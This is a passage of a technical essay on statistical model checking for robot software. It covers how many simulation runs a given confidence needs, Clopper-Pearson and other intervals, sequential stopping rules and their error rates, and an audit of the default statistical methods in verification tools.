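The figure of 0.499 is a poor guide to how often a real robot would fail. The block falls half the time in the model, and the original tree never recovers from a fall, so p should be 0.5. If the block fell in one run in 1,000, the same defect would give a p of 0.999. It is more useful to know that every fall led to a failure, and the exported runs show this more directly than p does.

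### How the running time grows

SMC Storm checked the assembly robot in under a second on a laptop processor. To test how the method scales to larger models, Henkel and colleagues compared it with BehaVerify, which translates behaviour trees for an exhaustive model checker. They modelled a robot that has to reach randomly placed goals on a square grid, and varied the grid's side length.

BehaVerify was faster up to a side length of about 110. Above that, AS2FM with SMC Storm was faster, because its running time grew linearly with the side length while BehaVerify's grew exponentially. Linear growth is expected here, since the number of runs depends on the precision, and the distance to a goal, and so the length of each run, grows in proportion to the side length.

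The comparison is limited because BehaVerify's checker can prove a requirement, while SMC Storm only estimates a probability. The example also comes from BehaVerify's own paper, although Henkel and colleagues left out that paper's other scaling example because they considered it tailored to BehaVerify's optimisations.

### How many runs a given precision takes

The two settings, 95% confidence and an error of 0.01, are enough to calculate in advance how many runs to do. The simplest way uses a bound that Okamoto proved in 1959, often called the Hoeffding bound after a more general inequality.

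Let k be the number of runs, p̂ the share that met the requirement, and ε the maximum error. The first step is to limit the probability that p̂ is too high by ε or more. Write Xᵢ for the result of run i, which is 1 or 0. For any positive number s, p̂ exceeds p by at least ε exactly when

e^(s·Σ(Xᵢ − p)) ≥ e^(s·k·ε)

By Markov's inequality, the probability that a positive random quantity reaches some level is at most its mean divided by that level. Because the runs are independent, the mean of the left-hand side is a product of k separate means. Each of these is at most e^(s²/8), whatever p is. The probability is therefore at most e^(k·s²/8 − s·k·ε). This is smallest for s = 4ε, which gives

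P(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−2kε²)

The same bound holds for an estimate that is too low by ε or more. Let δ be the permitted probability of a wrong interval, which is 0.05 for 95% confidence. If each side gets half of it, then e^(−2kε²) must be at most δ/2, and solving for k gives

k ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, this is 3.689 / 0.0002, or 18,445 runs after rounding up. Other settings give the following numbers:

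| Confidence | Maximum error | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 | 738 |
| 95% | 0.01 | 18,445 |
| 95% | 0.001 | 1,844,440 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 26,492 |
| 99.9% | 0.01 | 38,005 |

Making the error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many runs. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% only about doubles the number of runs, even though it cuts the permitted chance of a wrong interval by a factor of 50.

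The number of runs needed for a given ε depends on how the tool defines ε. In UPPAAL's *Semantics of the Statistical Queries*, for example, ε controls the width of the interval. If ε is the whole width in one tool and half the width in another, the same setting leads to run counts that differ by a factor of four.

### A tighter interval from the same runs

The Okamoto bound is wasteful because it requires the same number of runs for every p. Results vary most when p is 0.5. When p is 0.99, nearly all runs give the same result, so far fewer runs are needed to estimate p to the same precision.

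The Clopper-Pearson interval takes this into account by using the exact probability of each number of successes. Suppose 188 of 200 runs succeed. The lower end of the 95% interval is the value of p at which 188 or more successes would have a probability of 2.5%, and the upper end is the value at which 188 or fewer would. For any p outside the interval, the observed number would be surprisingly high or low.

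For s successes in k runs, Budde and colleagues give the formula

lower end = B(δ/2; s, k − s + 1)

upper end = B(1 − δ/2; s + 1, k − s)

where B(q; a, b) is the q-quantile of the beta distribution with parameters a and b, a function available in most statistical software. (If no run succeeds, the lower end is 0, and if all succeed, the upper end is 1.) For any true p, the interval misses p only when the number of successes falls into one of two tails, each with a probability of at most 2.5%. The coverage is therefore at least 95% for every p. It is usually somewhat higher, because the number of successes is a whole number and the tails rarely come to exactly 2.5%.

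The two methods give quite different intervals for the 188 successes:

| Method | 95% interval for 188 of 200 | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Okamoto | 0.844 to 1 (the formula gives 1.036, which is cut off at 1) | 0.156 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.898 to 0.969 | 0.071 |

An engineer can use the second interval, but not the first, to show that p is at least 0.85. Neither interval is enough to show that p is at least 0.9, although 94% of the runs succeeded.

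One can also use the Clopper-Pearson interval to choose the number of runs in advance. The interval is widest when exactly half of the runs succeed, so one looks for the smallest number of runs k at which even that interval is no wider than 2ε. For 95% confidence and an error of 0.01, Budde and colleagues get 9,701 runs, little more than half of the 18,445 that Okamoto's bound requires. If the proportion of successful runs is not near one half, the estimate is more precise than requested. For example, if 94% of the 9,701 runs succeed, the error is about 0.005.

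When p is close to 1, fewer than 9,701 runs are enough. If every run succeeds, 183 runs give a Clopper-Pearson interval narrower than 0.02. Checking the interval after each run and stopping once it is narrow enough can push the coverage below 95%. Budde and colleagues describe a two-stage method that avoids this problem. The engineer uses part of δ to get a rough interval from a first batch of runs, then calculates the size of a second batch using the p in that interval that requires the most runs.

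### What a reported probability of 1 establishes

After the repair, SMC Storm estimated a probability of 1 for the assembly robot, which Henkel and colleagues take to confirm that the software works as expected. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of runs.

Suppose each run fails with probability q. The probability that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − q)^n. If this is less than 5%, a clean record would be surprising, so the largest q that remains plausible at one-sided 95% confidence satisfies (1 − q)^n = 0.05. Solving for q gives

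q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. (A two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval allows only 2.5% on each side, so its factor is about 3.7.) For the four-legged robot that completed all 50 trials, the bound is 5.8%.

SMC Storm probably needed far fewer than 18,445 runs here. Budde and colleagues list its default as an adaptive method by Chen, which lets the number of runs depend on the results so far. (Whether such defaults keep their promised confidence is a matter for the audit of checking tools below.) SCAN, another checker from the CONVINCE project, also uses an adaptive method, and its code, which Docs.rs hosts as *smc_scan_core 0.1.0*, contains this formula:

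n = 4N · (1/4 − (|p̂ − 1/2| − 2ε/3)²)

N is the Okamoto number. At 95% confidence and an error of 0.01, an observed share of 0.499 requires about 18,440 runs, but a share of 1 requires only 489. If SMC Storm uses the same formula, its two results for the robot come from very different numbers of runs.

| Runs, all successful | Upper bound on the failure probability (95%, one-sided) |
|---|---|
| 489 | 0.61%, or 1 in 164 |
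| 9,701 | 0.031%, or about 1 in 3,200 |
| 18,445 | 0.016%, or about 1 in 6,200 |

The 489 clean runs are overwhelming evidence that the defect Henkel and colleagues found has been fixed, since a streak that long would be practically impossible if half of all runs still failed. They are much weaker evidence against undiscovered defects. A defect that spoils one run in 1,000 would go unnoticed in 61% of campaigns of 489 runs.

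The original defect could have gone unnoticed in the same way. If the model had used a drop rate of 1 in 1,000, there would again have been a 61% chance of seeing no failure in 489 runs, which would have given the faulty tree an estimate of 1. Even if a failure had appeared, p would have been 0.999, which differs from 1 by less than the permitted error. The unrealistically high drop rate made the defect easy to find. Exaggerating faults in a model therefore helps when looking for design errors, but the resulting probability no longer describes normal operation.

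No number of successful runs brings the bound down to zero, so a claim that p is exactly 1 needs a proof. Showing that failures are rarer than 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 successful runs with no failures, and showing that they are rarer than 1 in a million takes about 3 million, so very rare failures call for other methods.

### Choices without probabilities

The calculations so far assume that the robot's model has a single satisfaction probability p, but an MDP does not in general have one. According to Storm's documentation, the choice of action in an MDP has no probabilities attached, so an analysis has to consider every way of making it. Such choices typically come from the order in which parallel programs act and from details that the modeller left open.

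The assembly robot's model has many parts that run in parallel. A scheduler, or policy, is a rule that determines which part goes first whenever two are ready to act. Once the scheduler is fixed, the MDP becomes a Markov chain and p is well defined, though a different scheduler can give a different p.

Suppose, in a simplified example, that the block falls with probability 0.5 and that two messages are then waiting, "block fell" and "begin next move". The software recovers in time if it handles "block fell" first and misses the deadline otherwise. The probability p of meeting the deadline is 1 if the scheduler always puts "block fell" first, 0.5 if it always puts the other message first, and 0.75 if a coin toss decides.

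A statistical model checker that tosses the coin can estimate 0.75 to any precision, but no number of runs will show that the probability could be anything from 0.5 to 1. An exhaustive checker can calculate both ends of the range. For a safety requirement, the lower end matters unless there is evidence about the order in which the real software handles its messages.

The odds of the coin toss also depend on how the model is written. If the modeller splits the handling of "block fell" into two alternative actions that both lead to a recovery, there are three actions to choose from. Giving each an equal chance makes the probability of recovery two thirds and raises p to 0.83, although the robot behaves no differently.

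The documentation only partly explains how SMC Storm makes these choices. According to CONVINCE's *Template Class StatisticalModelCheckingEngine*, the engine accepts MDPs as well as Markov chains. CONVINCE's *Template Class StateGenerationBase* describes how the program lists the available actions, executes one and, if that action has several possible outcomes, draws one according to their probabilities. The description gives no rule for picking the action. Ghiorzi and Tacchella (2026) state in *The SCAN Statistical Model Checker* that SCAN currently gives all alternatives the same probability and that they plan more advanced methods. SMC Storm may well give its available actions equal probabilities too.

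Henkel and colleagues give one number for each version of the tree and no range, so their results are probabilities under that rule, whatever the rule is. The choice of rule probably makes little difference for the faulty tree, because the estimate agrees with the 0.5 that follows from the drop rate alone, and the defect is that the tree never repeats its check, regardless of the order of messages.

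The result of 1 for the repaired tree depends more on the rule. Suppose the recovery still fails if ten successive choices, each between two actions, all go the wrong way. If the checker picks each action with equal probability, this happens in one run in 1,024, and a set of 489 runs would miss it 62% of the time. On a real robot, where one program may be consistently slower than another, the same unlucky order could occur in every run. If the checker always picks the first action on its list, it might never produce that order, however long it runs.

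Some open choices are harmless because every order leads to the same result, and some checkers can recognise many of these during simulation. For others, an engineer can measure how often each alternative occurs on the real machine and put those frequencies into the model as part of the scenario distribution.

If the robot's own controller makes the choice, it can make it in the simulation too. Klauck, one of AS2FM's developers, took this approach, called "deep statistical model checking", in her dissertation. A trained neural network chooses the actions in an MDP, so its choices are part of the system under test, and the checker's estimate of p measures how good they are. Her test cases came from Racetrack, a simplified driving problem.

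## A walking robot run by a neural network: testing a threshold and deciding when to stop

The assembly robot's checker estimated p to within 0.01, but often an engineer only needs to know whether p is above a required level θ. Zarei, Wang and Pajic (2020), in *Statistical Verification of Learning-Based Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested this on three simulated machines with neural-network controllers. Their program checked the evidence as the runs came in and stopped once it looked strong enough. Their theorem bounding the probability of a wrong verdict is false.

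### Five seconds of walking

The most complex of the three machines is a two-legged robot. A network with two layers of 400 neurons reads the robot's state and sets six torques, one for each hip, knee and ankle. According to Zarei and colleagues, layers of this size were too large for the exhaustive verification tools of the time. The robot's feet start at random positions and speeds.

The robot has to cover a distance d within five seconds without drifting sideways, falling over or tilting too far:

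P( eventually[0,5] (x > d) and always[0,5] (|y| ≤ 0.5 and z ≥ 0.1 and |roll|, |pitch|, |yaw| ≤ 45°) ) > θ

Here x is the robot's forward position, y its sideways position and z its height. The formula inside the brackets is ordinary STL, and the probability applies to the whole run.

The other two machines are an underpowered car that has to get out of a valley before a deadline, and a magnet that a controller holds above an electromagnet. The magnet's position error, added up over five seconds, has to stay below a limit.

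For each requirement, the program repeats four steps:

1. Simulate a batch of new runs and count the successes s among all n runs so far.
2. If s/n is above θ, take "above" as the provisional verdict. If it is below θ, take "below".
3. Calculate how probable a result at least this far to that side would be if p were exactly θ. (This is one tail of the Clopper-Pearson calculation.)
4. If this probability, the significance level, is higher than the chosen limit of 1% or 5%, return to step 1. Otherwise stop and report the verdict.

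With θ = 0.5, for example, five successes in five runs have a significance level of 0.5⁵, or 3.1%. If the limit is 5%, the program would stop after the fifth run and report "above".

### What the tests found

"True" does not mean the same thing in all the published tables. For the car and the magnet, it means that p is below the threshold. For the walking robot, it means that the requirement holds, and the column labelled 1 − ε actually lists the values of ε, so an entry of 0.12 stands for a threshold of 0.88. These are the only readings consistent with the facts that extra time can only help the car and a longer distance can only make the robot's task harder.

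| Requirement | Range for p |
|---|---|
| Car reaches the top within 4 seconds | below 0.3 |
| ... within 7 seconds | 0.3 to 0.6 |
| ... within 10 seconds | 0.6 to 0.9 |
| Robot walks farther than 2.4 | 0.88 to 0.98 |
| ... farther than 3.0 | 0.80 to 0.88 |
| Magnet's error stays below 1.00 or 1.05 | below 0.5 |
| ... below 1.10 | 0.5 to 0.7 |

The tests needed few runs. At the 5% level, the average ranged from 2.2 to 72 runs for the car, 6.5 to 100 for the robot, and 2.5 to 120 for the magnet. The averages were highest when p seems to be close to the threshold.

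However, some of the robot's run counts are too low to be right. If p is exactly 0.8, the probability of 13 successes in 13 runs is 5.5%, so the program needs at least 14 runs before it can report that p is above 0.8 at the 5% level. But the table gives an average of only 6.7 runs for the distance of 2.4. Either the table is wrong or the program differed from its description, so the robot's ranges are less certain than the car's.

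Zarei and colleagues ran every test 100 times, took the majority verdict as the result, and reported how many runs agreed with it. At the 1% level, the lowest agreement was 98, which means two errors where one was expected. They attribute the extra error to the small number of repetitions, and this is reasonable because a test with an error rate of exactly 1% makes two or more errors in 100 repetitions about 26% of the time. At the 5% level, the lowest agreement was 92, for the magnet with a limit of 1.10 and a threshold of 0.5. Eight or more errors would occur about 13% of the time if the true error rate were 5%, but they would also be unsurprising if it were 9%, so 100 repetitions are too few to check the promised error rate.

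They do make the majority verdicts much more reliable than the verdict of a single test. For the magnet, the 100 tests contain about 12,000 runs in total.

### Why the stopping rule breaks its promise

Wang, Zarei and colleagues (2019) state the theorem in *Statistical Verification of Hyperproperties for Cyber-Physical System*. For a limit of 5%, the program gives the correct verdict with probability at least 95% whenever p is not equal to θ. In their proof, they group the tests by the run at which each test stops. They assert that more than 95% of the tests in each group are correct, and conclude that more than 95% of all tests are correct.

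The assertion confuses tests planned to be checked only after run 5 with tests that stop at run 5. In the first group, a wrong "above" is rare. The second group is selected by its results, so the 95% need not hold within it. Suppose θ = 0.5, the limit is 5%, the program checks after every run, and the true p is just under 0.5. The program can stop at run 5 only after five successes or five failures. These are almost equally probable, so about half of the tests that stop there wrongly report "above".

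The errors also accumulate, because every new look at the data is another chance to be misled:

| Look after run | Chance of a wrong "above" at this look alone | Chance of having stopped with a wrong "above" by now |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 8 | 3.5% | 5.1% |
| 11 | 3.3% | 6.3% |
| 13 | 4.6% | 7.9% |
| 16 | 3.8% | 8.8% |
| 18 | 4.8% | 9.9% |

The program cannot stop with "above" at any other run up to run 18. Although each look on its own stays within the stated error limit, the total chance of error across the looks exceeds that limit by run 8.

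The result is far worse if the program runs long enough. The share of successes keeps fluctuating around p. The law of the iterated logarithm, which describes the size of such fluctuations, implies that they eventually cross the program's stopping line even if p is exactly 0.5. By symmetry, half of those crossings are on each side, so the probability of a wrong verdict approaches 50% as p approaches 0.5 from below. Larger batches delay these crossings but do not prevent them.

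Budde and colleagues object to a related practice, stopping an estimate as soon as its Clopper-Pearson interval is narrow enough. They argue that this is unsound because the interval's width is generally correlated with the observed share of successes, so the stopping rule favours some results over others. A threshold test is more exposed to this problem, even though it ignores the width, because it stops when the observed share of successes is far enough from θ. The width depends mostly on the number of runs, which limits how much a width-based rule can favour stopping at a misleading moment.

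The stated error rate fails mainly when p is close to the threshold θ. With a true p of 0.4, the program gives a wrong "above" by run 18 in only 2.3% of tests. Most of Zarei and colleagues' verdicts are therefore probably correct, particularly since each is based on 100 repetitions. But an engineer with a single test does not know whether p is close to θ, and so cannot tell whether the stated error rate holds.

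### Wald's test

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test also allows a look after every run, yet it keeps its error rates. It is the test that Younes and Simmons brought into statistical model checking. The test compares the two ends of the indifference region, θ − δ and θ + δ. After s successes in n runs, it calculates how much better the upper end explains the results than the lower end:

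L = ((θ + δ) / (θ − δ))^s · ((1 − θ − δ) / (1 − θ + δ))^(n − s)

The test accepts the claim that p is high enough when L reaches (1 − α)/β, rejects it when L falls to α/(1 − β), and otherwise asks for another run. (As before, α limits the rejection of true claims and β the acceptance of false ones.)

Suppose θ is 0.9, δ is 0.05, and both error rates are 5%. The limits are then 19 and 1/19. Each success multiplies L by 0.95/0.85, or about 1.12, and each failure multiplies it by 0.05/0.15, or one third. The test accepts the claim after 27 successes in a row and rejects it after three failures in a row. Each failure cancels about ten successes. If p is 0.95, the test takes around 50 runs on average.

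To see why repeated looks do no harm here, think of L as the capital of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets that p is high. If p is really 0.85, the average factor per run is

0.85 · (0.95/0.85) + 0.15 · (0.05/0.15) = 0.95 + 0.05 = 1

The game is fair, so the gambler can't expect to gain from it, whatever the stopping rule. Ville's inequality makes this precise: in a fair game without debts, the probability of ever reaching 20 times the starting capital is at most 1/20. If p is below 0.85, the odds are even worse for the gambler. (With Wald's limit of 19 the bound is 1/19, or 5.3%, so his limits are very slightly too generous. A limit of 20 guarantees 5%.)

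The error rates of Wald's test do not apply when p is inside the indifference region, here between 0.85 and 0.95. Zarei and colleagues wanted to avoid this region because its size is somewhat arbitrary, but the calculation above shows that without it their rule has no useful error bound close to the threshold. When p is at either end of the region, Wald's test needs the fewest runs on average of any test with the same error rates. Zuliani and colleagues point out that for values in between, it may need many more runs than a test with a fixed number of runs.

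### A prior instead of an indifference region

Zuliani and colleagues do without an indifference region by starting from a prior distribution for p. They use a beta distribution with parameters a and b, which makes all values of p equally probable when a = b = 1. After s successes in n runs, Bayes' rule gives another beta distribution, with parameters s + a and n − s + b. Its mean is (s + a)/(n + a + b).

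For an estimate, their program takes an interval of fixed width around this mean and stops as soon as the interval contains p with the required posterior probability. They tried it on a simulated fuel controller for a petrol engine with randomly failing sensors. The requirement was that the fuel flow never stays at zero for a full second during the first 100 seconds. With 99% probability and a maximum error of 0.01, the program took 15,205 runs when p was about 0.36, but only 227 when p was close to 1. (Okamoto's bound requires 26,492 in both cases.)

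For a threshold, they use the Bayes factor, which compares how well "p is at least θ" and "p is below θ" predict the observed runs:

B = (π₁/π₀) · (1/F(θ) − 1)

π₀ is the prior probability that p is at least θ, π₁ is the prior probability that it is below θ, and F(θ) is the posterior probability that it is below θ. The test accepts the requirement when B exceeds a limit T and rejects it when B falls below 1/T.

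With T = 1,000 and a uniform prior, the fuel controller passed a threshold of 0.9 after 44 runs under the mildest fault rates, which is the number required when every run succeeds. F(0.9) is then 0.9⁴⁵, or 0.0087, and π₁/π₀ is 0.9/0.1 = 9, so the Bayes factor is about 1,022. The posterior probability that p is at least 0.9 is 99.1%. It would be 99.9% if the prior odds were even, but the uniform prior gives this range a probability of only 10%.

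Zuliani and colleagues prove that the probability of error is at most 1/T, which is 0.1% here. This bound applies to the error probability averaged over the prior on p, not to every individual value of p. For example, a controller with p just under 0.9 has about a 1% chance of producing 44 successes in a row and passing, which is ten times the bound.

The same distinction explains how Bayesian methods deal with repeated looks. The posterior depends on the runs and the prior, not on why the simulation stopped, so repeated looks do not invalidate it. But if someone tests a long series of machines whose p is just below the threshold, the error rate will exceed 1/T, because such a series does not match the prior.

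A well-chosen prior can save many runs. Under harsher fault rates, the test needed 710 runs to reject the threshold of 0.9 with a uniform prior, and 255 with a prior concentrated around the true value. Zuliani and colleagues had found that value with their own estimation program, though, and the 255 runs don't include the ones used for that estimate. They recommend a uniform prior for most purposes, since simulation takes little computing time and enough runs will outweigh a moderately wrong prior, though not one that gives the true value a probability of zero.

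### Looking as often as one likes

When runs are fast, the simplest remedy is to fix their number in advance. The walking robot's longest tests used about 160 runs and took about half a second. At that speed, 9,701 runs, enough to estimate p to within 0.01, would take about half a minute, so stopping early would save little time.

If early stopping matters, an engineer can divide the permitted error among a few planned looks at the results. The two-stage method for estimates does this, and it works for thresholds too. For example, the engineer might look after 100 runs and again after 1,000, allowing a 2.5% chance of error each time. By the union bound, the probability of a wrong verdict is then at most 5%. Budde and colleagues also describe a correction by Frey, which calculates a single stricter limit to use at every look. This correction is sound, but it is already very hard to compute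 for 100 to 1,000 runs.

The number of looks can be unlimited, as long as the shares of the error add up to no more than the total. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) compares several such schedules. One gives look number i a fraction 6/(π²i²) of the total, so if the total is 5%, the first three looks get 3.0%, 0.76% and 0.34%. If the share is instead halved at each look and the looks are equally spaced, the limits become stricter as fast as the data accumulate, and the intervals never shrink to a point.

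A confidence sequence avoids dividing the error. It is a series of intervals, one after each run, that all contain p with 95% probability. With ordinary confidence intervals, the 95% probability applies only to each interval separately. The survey *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) gives an equivalent definition: the interval contains p with 95% probability at every stopping time, even if the decision to stop depends on the results.

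One can build such a sequence from the gambling argument behind Wald's test. Each candidate value q has an imaginary gambler who starts with a capital of 1 and bets against q. Before each run, the gambler predicts the probability of success from the earlier runs, for example as (s + 1)/(n + 2) after s successes in n runs. After the run, the gambler's capital is multiplied by the predicted probability of the observed outcome, divided by that outcome's probability under q. If q is the true value, the game is fair, and the probability that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. One therefore discards q when the capital reaches 20, and the remaining values form the interval.

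With this prediction rule, the calculation becomes short. A value q remains as long as

(n + 1) · P(exactly s successes in n runs, if p = q) > 0.05

For 188 successes in 200 runs, this gives an interval from 0.863 to 0.982. The interval is wider than Clopper-Pearson's (0.898 to 0.969) but narrower than Okamoto's. It stays valid even if the engineer checks the results after every run.

The prediction rule is the mean of Zuliani and colleagues' posterior under a uniform prior. Here, the prior only affects the bets. A poor prior makes the intervals wider, but the 95% guarantee still holds for every value of p.

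*Universal Inference* (2019) explains that a confidence sequence also provides a threshold test, in which simulation continues until the interval no longer contains θ. With θ = 0.5, this takes at least eight successes in a row, compared with five under Zarei and colleagues' rule. With θ = 0.88, it takes at least 55, compared with 24 under their rule. If p is extremely close to θ, the test may go on for a very long time, as it should when there are too few runs to distinguish p from θ.

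Kueffner and colleagues use confidence sequences for a harder problem, in which a program must learn the unknown transition probabilities of a Markov decision process from samples. They found that most earlier methods for this problem reused the full error allowance each time they checked the data, which invalidates their correctness proofs. However, the researchers could not find a case where the existing programs based on Okamoto's bound failed reliably, because that bound is so conservative. Their own programs needed far fewer samples. The best one used on average 1.3 times as many as whichever method needed the fewest for each model, compared with 5.9 times for a sound method that divides the error allowance among Clopper-Pearson intervals and 50 times for the earlier sound method they used as a baseline.

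### Comparing robots on real hardware

Sequential tests save the most where each trial takes a person's time. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) compare the success rates of two policies, the programs that choose a robot's actions. In simulations, they repeated Barnard's test, a standard test for a fixed number of trials, after every new pair of trials. Its error rate rose above its 5% limit, the same failure as with the walking robot.

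Their own test, STEP, requires the user to set a maximum number of trials in advance and divides the permitted error evenly among all the steps up to that maximum. For each step, an optimisation program works out which success counts justify a verdict. On a two-armed robot that folded a towel, one policy succeeded in 56% of 50 trials and a version trained for longer succeeded in 92%. STEP needed the first 19 trials of each to establish which was better. With a maximum of 500 trials instead of 50, it needed 23. In another experiment, two policies put a carrot on a plate in 68% and 76% of 100 trials each, and STEP gave no verdict because 100 trials were not enough to confirm an eight-point difference.

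Knowing the maximum number of trials in advance can reduce how many are needed. In a simulated task where the policies succeeded in 40% and 56% of trials, STEP reached a decision after 131 trials of each policy, while a method that stays valid for any number of trials took 192. Wald's test took 128, but only because Snyder and colleagues gave it the observed success rates, which nobody has at the start of a real comparison.

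A partial-credit score carries more information than a pass or a fail. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports that sequential testing cut the number of simulations by 25% to 35%, and that partial-credit scores can reduce it further.

The number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of policies, and ten policies make 45 pairs. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) gives each pair a share of the permitted error. When the test settles one pair, its share passes to the undecided pairs, which makes them easier to settle. The method also concentrates new trials on the policies whose comparisons have the largest shares. It needed up to 50% fewer hardware trials than earlier methods with comparable guarantees.

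AnyRank can use simulator results to set the initial shares, so that pairs that look easy to separate come first. The shares must be fixed before the first hardware trial. If the simulator ranks the policies wrongly, the robots may need more trials, but the bound on the probability of a wrong ranking still holds.

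## An audit of the checking tools: does 95% confidence mean 95%?

Many engineers enter a confidence level and let the checking tool apply its default statistical method. Budde and colleagues surveyed the defaults of eleven statistical model checkers and published the final version in 2025 at TACAS, a conference on verification tools. Many of the defaults do not guarantee that the intervals contain p as often as the stated confidence level implies.

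### Calculating coverage exactly

If the number of runs is fixed in advance, anyone can calculate the coverage of an interval formula without simulation. With n runs there are n + 1 possible results, from 0 successes to n. For any assumed success probability p, the binomial distribution gives the probability of each result, and the formula gives the interval the tool would report. As Budde and colleagues explain, the coverage at p is the total probability of the results whose intervals contain p.

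Suppose a robot succeeds with probability 0.9 and a tool simulates ten runs. The Wald interval, which most textbooks teach, treats the observed share p̂ as normally distributed:

p̂ ± 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

The Wilson interval uses the same normal approximation but calculates the spread from each candidate value q instead of from p̂. It contains every q for which

|p̂ − q| ≤ 1.96 · √(q(1 − q)/n)

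The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities, as described for the assembly robot. The three formulas give these 95% intervals:

| Successes in 10 runs | Probability if p = 0.9 | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34.9% | 1 to 1 (misses) | 0.722 to 1 | 0.692 to 1 |
| 9 | 38.7% | 0.714 to 1 | 0.596 to 0.982 | 0.555 to 0.997 |
| 8 | 19.4% | 0.552 to 1 | 0.490 to 0.943 | 0.444 to 0.975 |
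| 7 | 5.7% | 0.416 to 0.984 | 0.397 to 0.892 (misses) | 0.348 to 0.933 |
| 6 | 1.1% | 0.296 to 0.904 | 0.313 to 0.832 (misses) | 0.262 to 0.878 (misses) |
| 5 or fewer | 0.2% | misses | misses | misses |
| **Coverage** | | **65.0%** | **93.0%** | **98.7%** |

For this robot, the Wald interval misses p about one time in three, although its stated error rate is one in twenty.

The calculation takes more work if when the tool stops depends on the results so far. One then has to list every combination of successes and runs at which the tool would stop, and calculate the probability of reaching each.

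### Why the textbook interval fails for reliable machines

Nearly all of the Wald interval's errors in the table come from the first row. When every run succeeds, p̂(1 − p̂) is zero, so the interval shrinks to the single point 1 and excludes every p below 1. The more reliable the machine, the more often this happens. With p = 0.999 and 1,000 runs, 37% of campaigns have no failures, and coverage is about 63%. For any fixed number of runs, coverage falls to zero as p approaches 1. The same happens when p is close to 0 and every run fails.

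Adding runs does not reliably improve coverage. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, give the example of an event with probability 0.5%, which could be a machine's failure. The coverage of the 95% Wald interval rises slowly to 94.5% at 591 runs, then drops to 79.2% at 592. The drop comes from campaigns with exactly one failure, which make up about 15% of all campaigns. Their interval for the failure probability ends at 0.5006% with 591 runs, just above the true 0.5%, but at 0.4997% with 592 runs, just below it.

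Brown and colleagues show that a 95% Wald interval can have less than 95% coverage even when it meets the condition textbooks often use, that the expected numbers of successes and failures are both at least 5 or 10. With p = 0.5 and 40 runs, both expected numbers are 20, but the coverage is only 91.9%. They also prove that as the number of runs grows, the worst-case coverage tends to at most 87.5% with a minimum of 5, and at most 92.6% with a minimum of 10.

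### Right on average, wrong for some machines

Wilson's interval is much better. Brown and colleagues find that its coverage, averaged over all values of p, is very close to the stated level. But coverage still drops well below 95% for some values of p near 0 and 1.

One of these drops occurs when the tool simulates 1,000 runs of a robot that fails, on average, once in 5,700. About 84% of such campaigns have no failures, and their intervals contain p. In the other 16%, even a single failure moves the upper end of the interval just below p, so the coverage is about 84%. With more runs, the drop moves to a more reliable robot instead of disappearing. Brown and colleagues calculate that coverage at the drop approaches 83.8% as the number of runs grows.

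These errors make the robot look less reliable than it is, whereas the Wald interval makes reliable machines look perfect. After n runs with no failures, Wilson's upper limit on the failure probability is about 3.84/n, slightly more cautious than Clopper-Pearson's 3.69/n. Wilson's drop in coverage near p = 1 is therefore much less dangerous for a safety claim than Wald's.

A "continuity correction" widens Wilson's interval to account for the number of successes being a whole number. In *What Are the Odds?*, Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) classed the corrected interval as a method that guarantees coverage for every p. All three also worked on the tool survey, whose 2024 preprint recommended the corrected interval as proven sound. Budde and colleagues withdrew that recommendation in the survey's final version because coverage can be too low at high confidence levels when p is close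 to 0 or 1.

We can check this with the same kind of calculation, using 1,000 runs, 99% confidence and a robot that fails once in 31,000 runs. A single failure again produces an interval that excludes p, and 3.2% of campaigns contain at least one failure, so the tool would be wrong about three times as often as its stated 1%. At 95% confidence, the corresponding drop in coverage is only to 94.9%, which is easy to overlook.

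### What the tools do by default

The survey covers two settings. In one, the user fixes the number of runs and the tool calculates the interval. In the other, the user fixes the precision and the tool decides how many runs to simulate. Budde and colleagues found these defaults for estimating probabilities:

| Tool | Number of runs fixed | Precision fixed |
|---|---|---|
| C-SMC | Okamoto (sound) | – |
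| COSMOS | Clopper-Pearson (sound) | Chow-Robbins |
| FIG | Wilson | repeated Student's t |
| HYPEG | – | repeated Student's t |
| MODES, before the survey | Okamoto (sound) | Chen |
| MultiVeStA | – | Chow-Robbins |
| PLASMA Lab | Okamoto (sound) | Okamoto (sound) |
| PRISM | Student's t | repeated Student's t |
| SBIP | Wald | Okamoto (sound) |
| SMC Storm | – | Chen |
| UPPAAL | Clopper-Pearson (sound) | repeated Clopper-Pearson |

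When the number of runs is fixed, five of eight tools use a sound method, though three of those five use the wasteful Okamoto bound. When the precision is fixed, only two of ten tools use a sound method, and both use the Okamoto bound.

The Chow-Robbins method calculates a Wald interval after every run and stops once the interval is narrow enough. Its coverage approaches the stated level as the requested interval gets narrower, but there is no guarantee for any particular width. It has the faults of both the Wald interval and repeated checking. A usable version needs a minimum number of runs, because otherwise it would stop after the first, when the interval always has zero width. Student's t interval replaces the 1.96 in Wald's formula with a slightly larger value that depends on the number of runs. This helps a little when there are few runs, but the interval still has zero width when every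 run succeeds.

UPPAAL uses a sound formula in a way that can break its guarantee. According to its documentation, *Confidence Intervals*, the tool applies the Clopper-Pearson method after each run if the user does not specify a number of runs. With the default settings, 95% confidence and an error of 0.05, it needs at most 411 runs, and only 72 when p is very close to 0 or 1. The documentation says the intervals should not miss the true probability more often than the chosen confidence level allows. Budde and colleagues calculated the coverage of this stopping rule at 90% confidence and found that it falls below 90% for some values of p. Users can avoid the problem by specifying the number of runs in the query. About 400 runs are always enough for an error of 0.05, so stopping early saves nothing when p is near 0.5.

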